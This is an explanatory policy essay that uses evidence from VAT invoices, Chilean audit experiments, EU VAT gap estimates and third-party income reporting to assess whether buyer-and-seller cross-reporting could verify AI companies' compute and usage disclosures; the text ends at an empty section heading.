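# Cross-verified reporting for AI compute and usage: lessons from VAT and tax information reporting

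## How do VAT invoices make firms check each other, and what would the AI equivalent be?

A value-added tax (VAT) is a tax on sales that businesses collect at every stage of a supply chain. Each business charges VAT to its customers, subtracts the VAT it has paid to its own suppliers, and sends the difference to the government. It needs its suppliers' invoices to make that subtraction, so a sale between two businesses usually leaves a record with both of them, and a tax authority can compare the records. J-PAL's *The Role of the VAT for Tax Enforcement* (2017), a policy brief from a research network that runs randomised trials, reports that 166 countries had a VAT in 2016, up from 47 in 1990. Part of the appeal was a belief that the tax would be partly self-enforcing.

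Governments now want to know how much compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models) AI companies hold and what they do with it. Much of what officials learn comes from the companies' own statements, and Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these may not be reliable. But chip sellers supply cloud providers, and cloud providers rent chips to the companies that train models, so each transaction has two parties who could report it.

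In a cross-verified reporting chain, the buyer and seller in each transaction both report it to an authority that can compare their reports. A VAT works this way wherever the tax authority collects both sides' records. No government has yet run such a chain for AI as a whole, so the case for one rests on tax evidence, narrower evidence about AI companies, and a good deal of inference from tax to AI.

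### Three sales at 20%

Suppose the VAT rate is 20%. A chip seller sells AI chips to a server builder for 100. The builder puts them into servers and sells the servers to a cloud provider for 150. The cloud provider rents them to a final customer for 250. These prices exclude tax, and for simplicity the chip seller has no taxed purchases.

| Seller | Buyer | Price before tax | VAT charged | Input credit | Net payment to the government |
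|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Server builder | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Server builder | Cloud provider | 150 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Cloud provider | Final customer | 250 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | | | | | 50 |

The input credit is the VAT a firm has paid to its suppliers, which it subtracts from the VAT it owes on its own sales. The builder, for example, collects 30 from the cloud provider, subtracts the 20 it paid to the chip seller, and sends the government 10. The three payments to the government add up to 50, or 20% of the final price. A 20% retail sales tax on the last sale alone would also raise 50. The two taxes are economically equivalent when everyone complies, apart from timing and the cost of running them, as *VAT Fraud and Evasion* (Keen and Smith 2007) shows with a similar example, but they are no longer equivalent when somebody cheats.

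Suppose the chip seller reports a sale of 60 instead of 100. It then owes 12 in VAT instead of 20 and keeps the other 8. But the builder holds an invoice for 100, which gives it a credit of 20, and it would lose 8 by agreeing to the lower figure. Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, states the general rule that the buyer gains by overstating the purchase and the seller gains by understating the sale, so their books disagree if each follows its own interest.

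In the middle of the chain, the chip seller and the builder gain almost nothing by agreeing to leave the sale off the books. With an invoice, the builder pays the chip seller 120 and the government 10, or 130 in all. Without one, it pays the chip seller 100 and, having no credit to claim, sends the government the full 30 on its own sale, which again makes 130. The chip seller ends up with 100 either way. The government loses nothing, because the builder pays the missing 20. Keen and Smith call the VAT "self-correcting, if not self-enforcing" for this reason, and add that a business gains only a small cash-flow advantage from buying untaxed.

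Buyers' demand for credits also draws sellers into the VAT system. A small firm with turnover below the registration threshold will often register anyway if it sells to other businesses, because its customers want invoices that the tax authority will accept when they claim credits.

The cross-check stops at the final customer. Households and exempt organisations cannot claim a credit; in Chile, where Pomeranz worked, public universities and hospitals were exempt. Such a customer pays the cloud provider 300 and has no tax reason to want an invoice. If the provider hides the sale, and also hides its purchase of servers so that its books look plausible, it avoids 50 of tax and gives up 30 of credit. That leaves 20 for the provider and the customer to split, perhaps through a price of 290. Some governments have used fines and lotteries to give shoppers a reason to ask for receipts. Slemrod and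 Velayudhan (2022), in *The VAT at 100*, a survey of the tax in practice, conclude that VAT is weak at the final stage, just as a retail sales tax is. VAT is still safer, because the government keeps the 30 it collected earlier in the chain, whereas under a retail sales tax it would have lost all 50.

The damage can also spread up the supply chain. Once the cloud provider has given up its credit, it no longer needs the builder's invoice and would rather buy servers untaxed for 150 than taxed for 180. The builder can then hide its own sale with the provider's cooperation, and may in turn stop wanting the chip seller's invoice. Pomeranz describes this as the mechanism unravelling from the bottom, and gives the condition under which a firm will join in. Let *s* and *c* be the firm's true sales and purchases, and *ŝ* and *ĉ* the amounts it reports. Hiding transactions on both sides pays only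 if *c* − *ĉ* ≤ *s* − *ŝ*, meaning the firm must hide at least as much in sales as in purchases. A firm in the middle of an honest chain cannot meet this condition, because its customers insist on invoices for everything it sells them.

### What "self-enforcing" means

Advocates of VAT often call it self-enforcing. The term combines three things that can exist separately: buyers have an incentive to obtain an invoice, the tax authority has two reports it can compare, and the authority acts when they differ.

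Buyers want invoices because they need them to claim the VAT credit. Keen and Smith point out that, unless the law creates a further incentive, a buyer has reason to get an invoice the authorities will accept but no reason to make sure the supplier has paid over the tax shown on it. They cite Hemming and Kay's 1981 judgement that the self-enforcing VAT is ultimately illusory.

Invoices reveal discrepancies only if someone compares them. When Pomeranz studied Chile in 2008 and 2009, most firms kept handwritten books of sales and purchases and did not send them in. Officials could read the books during an audit, but in general did not know which firms traded with each other. Most transactions left a paper trail, meaning records held by someone other than the taxpayer that the authority can consult, but routine comparison was less common. Korea tried to match invoices on a massive scale in the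 late 1970s, but Keen and Smith report that the attempt failed. Many richer countries now hold the records electronically, which allows automatic checks.

When two parties report the same transaction differently, the cause may be fraud, but it may equally be a typing error or an invoice that one firm booked in March and the other in April, so someone has to investigate. The Chilean tax authority used the data it did have to write to the taxpayers with the largest mismatches, about 50,000 a year, and withheld their refunds until they explained or corrected the discrepancies. Without some such consequence, a seller can issue a correct invoice, report a lower figure, and expect that nobody will check. Pomeranz, who tested the mechanism in two experiments with Chilean firms, finds the term "self-enforcement" misleading because the paper trail works only together with a credible threat from the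 tax authority.

The term "self-enforcing" is still useful as a matter of degree. A reporting rule is self-enforcing to the extent that the parties' own interests lead them to obey it with little auditing. This is more likely when a party loses something by not having an accurate document, when the other side's report can expose a false one, and when exposure is likely enough and penalized heavily enough to deter firms from taking the risk. The more the first condition holds, the less an authority has to spend on the other two. Matching can't catch joint omission, where buyer and seller agree that neither will report, because no mismatch appears. VAT resists joint omission in the middle of the chain because, as the comparison of 130 against 130 shows, the parties gain nothing from it.

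### The chain from chips to tokens

AI's supply chain is roughly suited to this kind of cross-checking. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces it from chip design and manufacture, through the data centres that accumulate the chips, to the companies that use them. Two companies dominated the early stages. NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, and Taiwan's TSMC made most of the advanced chips.

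The supply chain widens below NVIDIA, which sells some chips directly to the companies that will run them, some to server builders such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro, and some to a handful of large distributors, which usually pass them on to resellers. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the resellers as many small firms around the world, and judge that following every chip through all of them would not be feasible. A cloud provider, a company that rents out compute, then installs the machines. A model developer trains AI models on them, and customers use the finished models, often through an app or a connection to their own software.

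The first buyer of a chip may thus be several steps from its eventual user. In *Segment Information*, part of its annual filing for fiscal 2026, NVIDIA estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe. A government that saw only NVIDIA's direct sales would assign many chips to the wrong continent.

| Link | What passes | What the seller could report | What the buyer could report |
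|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer to server builder or distributor | Chips | Type, number, serial numbers, buyer | Type, number and serial numbers received |
| Server builder or reseller to cloud provider | Servers containing chips | Serial numbers, delivery address, buyer | Serial numbers installed, and in which data centre |
| Cloud provider to model developer | Chip-hours | Chip-hours billed to each customer | Chip-hours bought, and the jobs they ran |
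| Model developer to customer | Tokens | Tokens billed to each customer | Tokens bought, and what for |

A chip-hour is one AI chip allocated or running for one hour. Sastry and colleagues note that cloud providers often bill by the chip-hour. A token is a word or part of a word. Models take in and produce text as tokens, and developers commonly set prices per token.

Much of the paperwork already exists. Avellar and Grunewald list purchase orders, commercial invoices, bills of lading and warehouse receiving reports for chip shipments. Heim and colleagues observe that cloud providers must keep records to bill their customers and manage their machines. A cross-verified chain would add a duty for both parties to send comparable records to the same place.

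The table differs from VAT in two ways. VAT counts money at every link, while the unit in the AI chain changes from chips to chip-hours to tokens. A buyer and seller can compare their reports directly because both use the same unit, but comparing one link with the next requires a conversion, and some conversions give only an upper limit. A thousand chips running continuously for a year supply 8.76 million chip-hours, so a provider with a thousand reported chips that bills for ten million has either made a mistake or has chips that do not appear in the reports. If it bills for five million, the remaining chip-hours may have gone unused or may have gone to a customer it didn't report.

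The other difference is that some developers supply their own compute, so there is no sale and no second party to report it. Heim and colleagues point out that some developers run their own data centres.

### Compute disclosures and usage disclosures

The four links carry two kinds of information. The upper links mostly yield compute disclosures, which cover how many chips exist, how powerful they are, where they are, and who owns or controls them. The lower links mostly yield usage disclosures, which cover whether the chips were training a model or serving it to users, for which customer, and for what purpose.

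Regulators want compute disclosures because the largest models need very large clusters of chips, which are much easier to find and count than algorithms or data. Sastry and colleagues argue that knowing who holds these clusters helps a government see which companies could build the most capable systems, now and in a few years. Export controls are a more immediate reason. An agency that has banned sales of certain chips to certain countries wants to know whether the chips it allowed to be sold are still where they should be.

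But knowing who owns a large data centre reveals little about how it is used, because the owners rent most of them out. A warehouse of chips could be training one enormous model, training hundreds of small ones, or running models that answer questions from the public. Regulators need to tell these uses apart to apply rules that take effect above a threshold of training compute. These thresholds are set as a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up a computing job.

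Serving also matters in its own right. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) observes that existing thresholds cover training but not inference, the running of a finished model, although developers increasingly get better results by letting a model compute for longer on each question. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might require only 10²⁴ in another that uses more compute when it runs. A regulator who tracked only training would miss the second design.

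Usage is harder to report than capacity. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could probably use billing and hardware data to tell large training runs from large-scale serving and to estimate the computation involved. Providers could not confirm what data went into a model without looking at the customer's code and data, and they largely have to take the customer's word about what the computation is for. Reporting usage also raises privacy concerns, which Ansari considers more serious for inference because monitoring individual queries directly affects the people who typed them.

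Several proposals already call for checking one party's records against another's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that authorities obtain several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server builders, and compare them with the clusters that owners declare. This is close to matching a seller's invoice with a buyer's purchase book.

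Heim and colleagues describe a similar comparison one step further down the supply chain. In their example, a developer tells its cloud provider that it used its chips for several small models and no large one, and the provider checks the statement against what it can see. Here a private company makes the comparison and passes on only the inconsistencies for investigation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) links compute reports to usage reports through "compute accounting". A data-centre operator adds up the computation used for all its declared and verified activities and compares the sum with the total computation its chips could have performed. If the difference is too small for a forbidden training run, the operator has shown that none took place. This method requires an accurate chip count, so the usage reports can be no more reliable than the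 compute reports.

### A report with no credit attached

Any AI version faces the difficulty that a compute report carries no input credit. Suppose a law required the chip seller to report that it shipped 1,000 chips and the server builder to report that it received them. Under VAT, a builder without the invoice in the worked chain is 20 worse off, but under this law a builder that fails to report is worse off only if somebody catches it. The builder therefore has no reason to press the chip seller for an accurate record, and if it is buying for a customer whom the seller may not lawfully supply, both will prefer silence. The next stage doesn't correct the omission either, because an unreported chip does not raise anybody's bill further down the chain.

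A legislature can readily create the second of the three conditions for self-enforcement by ordering both parties to report, and can meet the third by funding an agency to follow up mismatches. The first condition, which accounts for most of the self-enforcement in the middle of a VAT chain, is missing for AI. This is an inference from how the tax works, since no one has tried the AI version. Requiring both parties to report would still be better than relying on one party's report. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of the documents that AI vendors fill in about their own products for public-sector buyers, found incentives so misaligned that the documents could appear to disclose information without giving the buyer the means to verify it.

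The natural remedy is to attach money to the report, and existing proposals would do so for other reasons. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a tax on AI could draw on existing auditors and on records that tax authorities already hold for many AI firms. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give a more detailed proposal for a token tax, a percentage surcharge on the tokens a developer bills. The cloud provider that runs the model would keep its own token logs, and the tax authority would check the developer's figures against them. Irwin, Wu and Barez concede that the problem of counting tokens reliably from outside the model is unsolved, and that companies running open models on their own machines would escape the tax.

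Even so, a token tax is very different from a VAT because it falls only on final consumption and exempts sales between businesses. Business customers would demand invoices under a VAT, but under a token tax they have no credit to claim and so no reason to ask for one. The customers who do pay the tax can't claim a credit either, like the household at the end of the worked chain. Irwin and colleagues worry about a developer that overcharges its users while under-reporting tokens to the authority. The user's bill would then conflict with the developer's return, but the user gains nothing by sending the bill in. The check therefore has to come from the cloud provider's log, and where the cloud provider and the developer are one company, that company produces both the log and the return.

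## How much does the VAT paper trail raise compliance?

For a long time there was little evidence on whether VAT invoices reduce evasion. Pomeranz notes that earlier studies compared countries to see whether those that adopted a VAT later collected more tax. These comparisons are hard to interpret because a country that introduces a VAT may also be improving its tax administration in other ways.

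An ideal experiment would randomly put some firms under a VAT and the rest under a retail sales tax, but no government is likely to do that. Working with the Chilean tax authority, Pomeranz instead randomly varied firms' fear of an audit and looked at which parts of their tax returns changed. Chile suited the experiment because it had a single VAT rate of 19%, few exempt industries and no minimum size for registration, so differences in behaviour were unlikely to come from differences in the rules. Evasion was also substantial, with official estimates since 1990 ranging from 12% to 27%.

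### The audit letters

The first experiment covered 445,734 firms, nearly every active firm in the country except the largest. About three quarters of them sold less than $100,000 a year. The tax authority wrote to 102,031 of these firms, chosen at random, mostly in December 2008 and the rest five months later. The letter said that the authority had selected them for analysis and could summon them for an audit if it found irregularities. This was true, but the authority routinely analysed every firm, so the letter committed it to very little. Pomeranz had tested the wording on almost 100 business owners and employees in the queues at tax offices. Their most common reaction was that the authority was going to audit the firm.

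Two smaller groups, of about 18,500 firms each, received different letters. One praised Chile's high level of tax compliance and encouraged firms to maintain it, and the other described new features on the tax authority's website. The remaining 306,605 firms received no letter.

Median declared VAT among firms sent the audit letter soon rose by about 12% relative to firms that received no letter, then returned to the same level as theirs over about 15 months. Over the first four months, the increase averaged 1,326 pesos a month, or 7.6% of the median. J-PAL converts this to $2.65, on a median payment of about $35. The website letter had no significant effect, so firms were not simply reacting to getting a letter from the tax authority. The appeal to good citizenship also had very little effect, though it slightly raised the share of firms that declared any VAT.

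The extra tax alone shows only that some firms had been underpaying and that the authority could frighten them. The evidence about invoices comes from which lines of the tax return the extra tax appeared on. Chilean VAT returns list a firm's purchases, its sales to other firms and its sales to final consumers on separate lines. Another firm also records the purchases and the sales to other firms, but usually nobody else records the sales to consumers. Pomeranz compared the lines for the 133,156 firms that sold to both other firms and consumers.

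| Line on the return | Record held by another firm? | Reporting more than a year earlier, without the letter | Change due to the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to final consumers | No | 45.0% | +1.33 points |
| Sales to other firms | Yes | 38.4% | +0.12 points (not significant) |
| All sales | In part | 55.4% | +1.17 points |
| Purchases | Yes | 53.3% | +0.16 points (not significant) |

The measure counts the firms whose figure for a month exceeded their figure for the same month a year before. Pomeranz used it because VAT payments vary so widely that a few enormous returns would dominate any average. A change of 1.33 points may understate the share of firms that responded, because a firm that raised its declared sales could still be below last year's level, or could have been above it already. The measure is useful for comparing one line with another, and by this measure almost the whole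 response was in sales to consumers. The same pattern appears when Pomeranz compares the lines within each firm, which removes the effect of differences between firms in size, honesty or willingness to take risks.

### Why a small response is good news

After receiving the letter, the Chilean firms corrected their consumer sales rather than their sales to other firms. This suggests that they had been hiding much less of their trade with other firms to begin with, because they knew those customers kept records. If a hardware shop sold half its stock to builders and half to households, and had been hiding 20% of each, a worried shopkeeper would correct the builder sales first, because an auditor could find them in the builders' purchase books but would have no such records for the household sales.

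The inference holds only if sales to firms and sales to consumers do not differ in some other way that affects the response. Pomeranz could not randomise who the customer was. She also could not directly rule out that firms read the letter as a warning specifically about retail sales, although nothing in her interviews suggested that they did.

The response to the letters could also be small because a seller and a business customer have both left a sale off their books. An auditor who checks either firm's books would then find no record of the sale, so a letter about audits gives the seller less reason to report it. As the example in the previous section showed, firms in the middle of a chain gain nothing from hiding a sale together, so this is unlikely to explain the result across the whole economy. But near the end of the chain, a retailer that hides its sales also wants to hide its purchases.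 A small response is therefore not enough to distinguish honest reporting from joint concealment.

The paper trail did not deter all evasion either, since firms with no consumer sales evidently still had some VAT left to declare. When Pomeranz included firms that sell only to consumers or only to other businesses, the letter raised the share paying more VAT than a year earlier by about 2.3 percentage points in the first group and 0.7 points in the second.

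Small firms responded more strongly than large ones. Two possible explanations are that large firms have more employees who could report them and that small firms sell more to consumers. In the specification Pomeranz considers more reliable, the share of sales going to consumers accounts for almost two thirds of the difference. She advises caution about the exact fraction because firm size and consumer sales are correlated, and whichever is measured with more error will look less important than it is. Still, small firms' reputation for evasion seems to come partly from selling to consumers.

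The estimated marginal return on letters to the very smallest firms was as high as 24 times their cost, excluding fixed costs and any damage to the tax authority's reputation. That damage could matter, because Pomeranz doubts that an authority can keep sending such letters without doing more audits. The second wave, sent five months after the first, worked at least as well, raising the median by up to 18%, so the threat did not lose its effect immediately.

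### Audits that reached the suppliers

For the other experiment, Pomeranz and the tax authority chose 5,600 very small firms among which the paper trail seemed to be failing. The firms were mostly rural, more than half were in agriculture, and their returns looked suspicious. On average, their reported sales were only about two thirds of their reported purchases, and many had kept reporting such losses month after month without closing. The authority planned to audit all of them. In December 2008 it sent letters to a random half warning of an audit between June and August 2009, delivering some by hand because many of the firms had no valid postal address.

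Pomeranz wanted to know what happened to the trading partners of firms told of an audit. The predicted effect depends on whether the firm had been hiding purchases or sales. Suppose a farm has been buying seed off the books and, on hearing of the audit, starts asking the seed merchant for receipts. The merchant now has to declare those sales and pays more VAT. If the farm also starts issuing receipts to a food wholesaler, the wholesaler can claim a larger credit and pays less.

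If the farm and its trading partners had instead been issuing receipts all along but reporting figures that did not agree, news of an audit would give both the merchant and the wholesaler a reason to correct their returns, and both would pay more tax. When both kinds of evasion are present, suppliers should pay more, while clients could pay more or less. If rumours of a crackdown had simply spread among local businesses, suppliers and clients should react alike.

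Among suppliers of the firms that had received the warning, the share declaring more VAT than a year earlier rose by 4.28 percentage points, from a base of about 52%. Among clients of those firms, the share changed by −0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The supplier estimate fell only slightly, to 4.14 points, after controlling for firm size, the share of sales to consumers and how hard each industry is to monitor. J-PAL's interpretation is that the warned firms asked their suppliers for receipts to prove their costs before the auditors arrived.

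The trading partners were also much bigger than the firms that received the warnings. Their median VAT declaration was about 300,000 pesos a month, or roughly $600, while the median for the suspect firms was zero. A warning to a tiny farm could therefore change the returns of a much larger business further up the chain. An authority that judges an audit only by what the audited firm pays will undervalue it. But the higher payments by suppliers are not all a net gain to the government. Pomeranz points out that breaking up collusion in the middle of a chain can simply shift the tax bill from firms further down the chain to those further up.

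The second experiment gives more direct evidence of the mechanism than the first, but from a smaller sample. The authority audited only 1,527 firms, or 27%, because the notices went out late and a very large earthquake followed. Those audits identified 2,829 trading partners. The earthquake was unrelated to which firms had received a warning, and the audited firms in the two groups looked similar, except that the warned group contained somewhat more farms. A firm expecting an audit could have removed its most delinquent suppliers from the books. Pomeranz found no sign of this in the number or type of partners recorded, and such tampering would have made the effect look smaller than it was.

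The estimates are also fairly imprecise. Given the standard errors, the effect on suppliers could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 percentage points, and the effect on clients could be up to about 3 points in either direction. The evidence that suppliers responded is therefore stronger than the evidence that clients did not. The outcome is again the share of firms declaring more than before, so the experiment does not show how much money the suppliers had been hiding.

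Neither experiment measures the percentage by which invoices raise compliance, because every firm in both was already in the VAT system and Pomeranz had no comparison group without a paper trail. Her results support the narrower conclusions that firms evade less on transactions that another firm records, and that threatening a buyer with an audit can also improve its suppliers' compliance.

### What routine matching could add

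The Chilean authority achieved this without routinely seeing most firms' books. Only very large firms and a small number of online filers had to send theirs in. The deterrence Pomeranz measured came from the possibility that an official would compare two firms' books.

This is encouraging for governments that lack the resources to match every record, because a record held by the other party can deter misreporting even when nobody routinely checks it, provided that somebody could. However, Chile had other safeguards. The tax authority stamped every receipt in advance to prevent forgery and numbered them so that a firm had to explain any missing ones during an audit. Officials regularly visited shops to check that books were in order and that customers received proper receipts. The authority also had a reputation for effectiveness and low corruption. Pomeranz is unsure whether corruption would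 strengthen or weaken the effect elsewhere. Written records leave a dishonest official less discretion, but a firm that can bribe the auditor has less reason to fear those records.

The experiments can't show how much more an authority would gain by collecting both parties' records and comparing them automatically. In principle, the gain should be largest where audits are rare and firms know it, as among the rural firms in the second experiment. Where firms already expect an auditor to check their customers' books, there is less evasion left to detect. Pomeranz thought that electronic receipts, which Brazil and Kenya had recently introduced, might bring high returns, and called for more research on them.

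Businesses in Portugal report invoice data to the tax authority through a system called e-Fatura, and their invoices carry a QR code and a unique document number. According to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Lets About 900 Million Euros of VAT Slip Away* (2026), a European Commission country report credits these and other measures for Portugal's low VAT losses. Portugal lost about 4% of the VAT due in 2023, down from around 8% in 2019. The EU average in 2023 was 9.5%.

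The timing of Portugal's improvements fits e-Fatura only loosely. Some of the measures on the Commission's list took effect only in 2023, including the extension of e-Fatura to foreign companies and of compulsory electronic invoicing to smaller firms selling to public bodies, so they can't explain improvements in earlier years. Portugal also changed several things at once, and the country report has no comparison group without e-Fatura, so it provides much weaker evidence than the Chilean experiments. Claims about other digital systems have the same weakness. VATupdate, a tax news site, puts the average reduction in VAT losses from standardised digital audit files at 3 percentage points, but gives no study design that could separate the effect of the files from that of other changes.

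### The EU's VAT gap

Both of those claims rest on the VAT gap, the most widely quoted measure of VAT compliance. Researchers use national accounts to estimate how much VAT the economy should have produced, then subtract the VAT the government collected. ZEW, a German economic research institute that works on the estimates for the European Commission, calls this a top-down method on its project page *VAT Gap in Europe*. The method starts from total consumption and does not involve inspecting any firm's invoices.

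The Commission's latest headline figure for the EU's annual VAT shortfall, from November 2026, is about €125 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces €200b tax black hole as Commission urges united reforms* (2026). The most detailed recent breakdown, published in December 2025, covers 2023. The gap that year was €128 billion, or 9.5% of the VAT due, up from €101 billion and 7.9% in 2022, according to Enache's summary in *The EU's Questionable VAT Policy*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation think tank.

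Invoices don't account for all of the roughly 90% of VAT that is collected. Some of it comes from firms that would have paid anyway, and some from large, closely watched retailers that would probably have paid much of a sales tax too. The VAT gap doesn't show how much the same countries would have collected without invoices, so it can't isolate the effect of invoicing.

The uncollected tenth of VAT also doesn't measure how badly invoices fail, because some of it was not evaded. Enache points to legal tax planning and to VAT that firms declared but could not pay because they went bankrupt. Bloomberg Law's *Uncollected VAT in Europe Amounts to €128 Billion, Report Finds* (2025) also lists filing errors and a lack of administrative capacity. Much of the deliberate evasion presumably happens at the final sale to consumers, so a country could have a large VAT gap even if the paper trail between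 firms is effective.

Some of the VAT loss depends on the invoice system. In missing trader fraud, a firm charges VAT and disappears without paying it over, while its customer still claims the credit. *Developments at EU level for the fight against VAT fraud* (Peeters, 2026), a presentation by a Commission official, gives a range of €12–32 billion for this fraud.

Differences between countries also indicate that invoices alone don't determine the size of the VAT gap. All EU members run an invoice-based VAT under common EU rules, yet in 2023 the gap ranged from 1% in Austria to 30% in Romania. The gap can change quickly, too. Ireland's rose by 6 points in a single year, to 8.3%, and Croatia's fell by 3.7 points, to 7.7%. Ireland's rise is unlikely to be due to businesses suddenly asking their suppliers for fewer invoices. Enache reports that the Commission attributes the overall increase to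 VAT revenue growing more slowly than the estimated amount due, but this nearly restates the definition of the gap.

She also looked at whether rising bankruptcies could explain falling compliance, but the correlation between the two was only 0.19. In the Netherlands, bankruptcies rose sharply while compliance improved.

The VAT gap estimates are unstable. CASE's *VAT gap in the EU*, the 2024 edition of the same series, put the 2022 gap at 7%, or €89.3 billion. A year later, the 2022 estimate was 7.9%, or €101 billion. The estimate for 2021 rose by 1.6 points over two rounds of revisions, and by more than 4 points for several countries, including Germany and Italy. This was partly because many governments had let firms postpone VAT payments from 2020 to 2021, which inflated 2021 revenue and made compliance look better than it was. The 1.6-point revision is more than half the size of the 3-point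 effect that VATupdate attributes to digital audit files.

The VAT gap still gives finance ministries a rough idea of how much revenue is missing, and a gap of 30% in Romania probably does indicate a serious problem. But it adds very little to the Chilean experiments as evidence on whether invoices deter evasion.

### Where the effect is strong and where it fades

The evidence is strongest for sales between registered firms in a country where an audit is a real possibility. Even there, the paper trail covers only part of the economy. Unregistered firms can't issue valid invoices, and Pomeranz cites research by de Paula and Scheinkman which found that, under a VAT, registered firms tend to trade with one another, as do unregistered firms. A whole supply chain can therefore drop out of the system, with no honest firm in it to demand a receipt. In poorer countries, production chains also tend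 to be shorter and households make more for themselves, which leaves fewer transactions to record.

Consumers have no VAT credit to claim at the final sale, so some governments have let them deduct part of the VAT from their income tax. Pomeranz suggests that authorities also direct more audits at these sales. Most of the extra tax her letters brought in came from sales to consumers, and an audited retailer that starts asking for receipts may lead its suppliers to comply as well. However, these audits cost more because retailers are smaller on average and the auditor has no customers' books to check.

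If firms at the end of the chain can evade more easily than those in the middle, they face a lower effective tax rate, and Pomeranz points out that this may encourage firms to merge the last stages of production. A manufacturer that opens its own shops turns a recorded sale into an internal transfer. It is not known whether tax evasion has led many firms to do this, but the possibility is relevant to AI, where some developers already run their own data centres. If a reporting rule brought more scrutiny to computing capacity that developers bought than to capacity they owned, it could give them one more reason to build their own.

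The rural Chilean firms were subject to the same VAT as everyone else, with the same stamped receipts and the same credits for purchases, but many apparently judged, probably correctly, that nobody would check. Their suppliers' returns changed only after the authority announced that it would audit the firms. An AI regulator that ordered chip sellers and cloud providers to file matching reports could have the same problem if companies expected it not to read them. It might not have to compare every pair of reports, since the Chilean authority never did, but companies would have to believe that it could get the other side's records and would act on what it found. That belief may not last, because the effect of the Chilean letters had worn off after 15 months.

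## What happens when someone else reports a taxpayer's income?

Income tax authorities in richer countries seldom have to inspect anyone's books to learn what a person earned, because an employer or a bank has already told them. Under this system, called information reporting, a third party must tell the tax authority what it paid to a taxpayer. The third party is reporting on someone else's tax and usually has little to gain from lying, whereas the buyer and seller under a VAT each report their own tax and usually have conflicting interests. A bank saves nothing by understating a depositor's interest, and an employer that understates its wage bill loses a deduction from its own profits. The taxpayer generally gets a copy of the report, and so knows which figure the authority has.

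A report from someone else matters because it changes the taxpayer's odds of getting caught. In the standard economic model of evasion, a taxpayer who hides a dollar of income keeps the tax on it, τ, if nobody notices, and otherwise pays the tax plus a penalty of θτ. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will hide the dollar whenever the chance of getting caught, *p*, is below 1/(1 + θ). If the penalty is half the evaded tax, that person will hide the dollar unless *p* is at least two thirds. No tax authority audits close to two thirds of its taxpayers, so the model seems to predict cheating almost everywhere.

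But *p* is not the same for every kind of income. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal assume in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017) that *p* jumps to its maximum as soon as a return shows less income than third parties have reported, because the tax authority can then find the difference without an audit. They take this assumption from a Danish study that tested the idea with random audits.

### The Danish audits

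High compliance on wages could also mean that wage earners are honest. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues tried to separate honesty from lack of opportunity in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), using a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen filers in both groups.

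The auditors found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that taxpayers had reported themselves. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income. Past audits and letters threatening an audit led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither changed how much third-party-reported income they declared. As in Chile, the threat of an audit improved reporting mainly where nobody else had recorded the figures. Honesty alone can hardly explain this difference, since honest taxpayers would have had nothing to correct on either kind of income.

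"Almost no evasion" here means almost none that the auditors could detect. They worked largely from documents, and if an employer pays a worker in cash and neither reports it, there may be no document to find. Kleven and colleagues recognised that the audits would mostly miss such wages.

### Misreporting rates in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) groups income by how much of it third parties report and whether they also withhold tax, which means deducting it from the payment and sending it to the government. The rates below, from the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), are understated income minus overstated income, as a share of what taxpayers should have reported.

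| Reporting by third parties | Main types of income | Net misreporting, 2014–2016 | Projected tax understated, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial, with withholding | Wages and salaries | 1% | $9 billion |
| Substantial, no withholding | Interest, dividends, pensions, Social Security | 6% | $22 billion |
| Little or none | Sole proprietors' profits, farms, rents | 55% | $179 billion |

Partnership income and capital gains, on which the IRS receives some information, account for another $71 billion.

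Sending the IRS a report on every sole proprietor would not necessarily cut misreporting from 55% to 6%. People were not randomly assigned to draw a pension or run a restaurant, and the two groups differ in many ways besides whether someone else reports their income. Wages are also subject to withholding, so the 1% rate doesn't measure the effect of reporting alone.

The rates also measure different things, because a wage is a single payment while a business profit is what remains after costs. Suppose a shop has $100,000 in sales, spends $80,000 and leaves $10,000 of its sales off its tax return. The hidden amount is only a tenth of its sales, but it is half of its profit, so the IRS measure would put its misreporting at 50%. A worker who hid a tenth of a salary would have a misreporting rate of 10%.

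The 55% includes income that no auditor found, because the IRS scales up its audit results to allow for what examiners miss. The Danish figures cover only evasion that auditors detected. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the IRS has been working with an outside group on a new way to adjust for missed income.

The 2022 amounts also don't measure how people behaved in 2022, because the IRS took compliance rates from audits of 2014–2016 returns, assumed they had not changed, and applied them to newer data. EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reported that an update due in autumn 2025 was still missing in mid-November 2026. In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Barry Johnson, who was the agency's chief data officer when it published the 2022 projections, argues that without the update it will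 be harder to judge how recent staffing and tax law changes have affected compliance.

Changing the rules for a single line of the return avoids some of these problems. When the US began to require a Social Security number for each dependant a taxpayer claimed, seven million claims disappeared, most of them fraudulent. *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) cites this as a past success for extra information. Dependants are an easy case, though, because a child either has a number or doesn't. A business return has two large figures, and a third party may report only one of them.

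### Correcting one line and changing another

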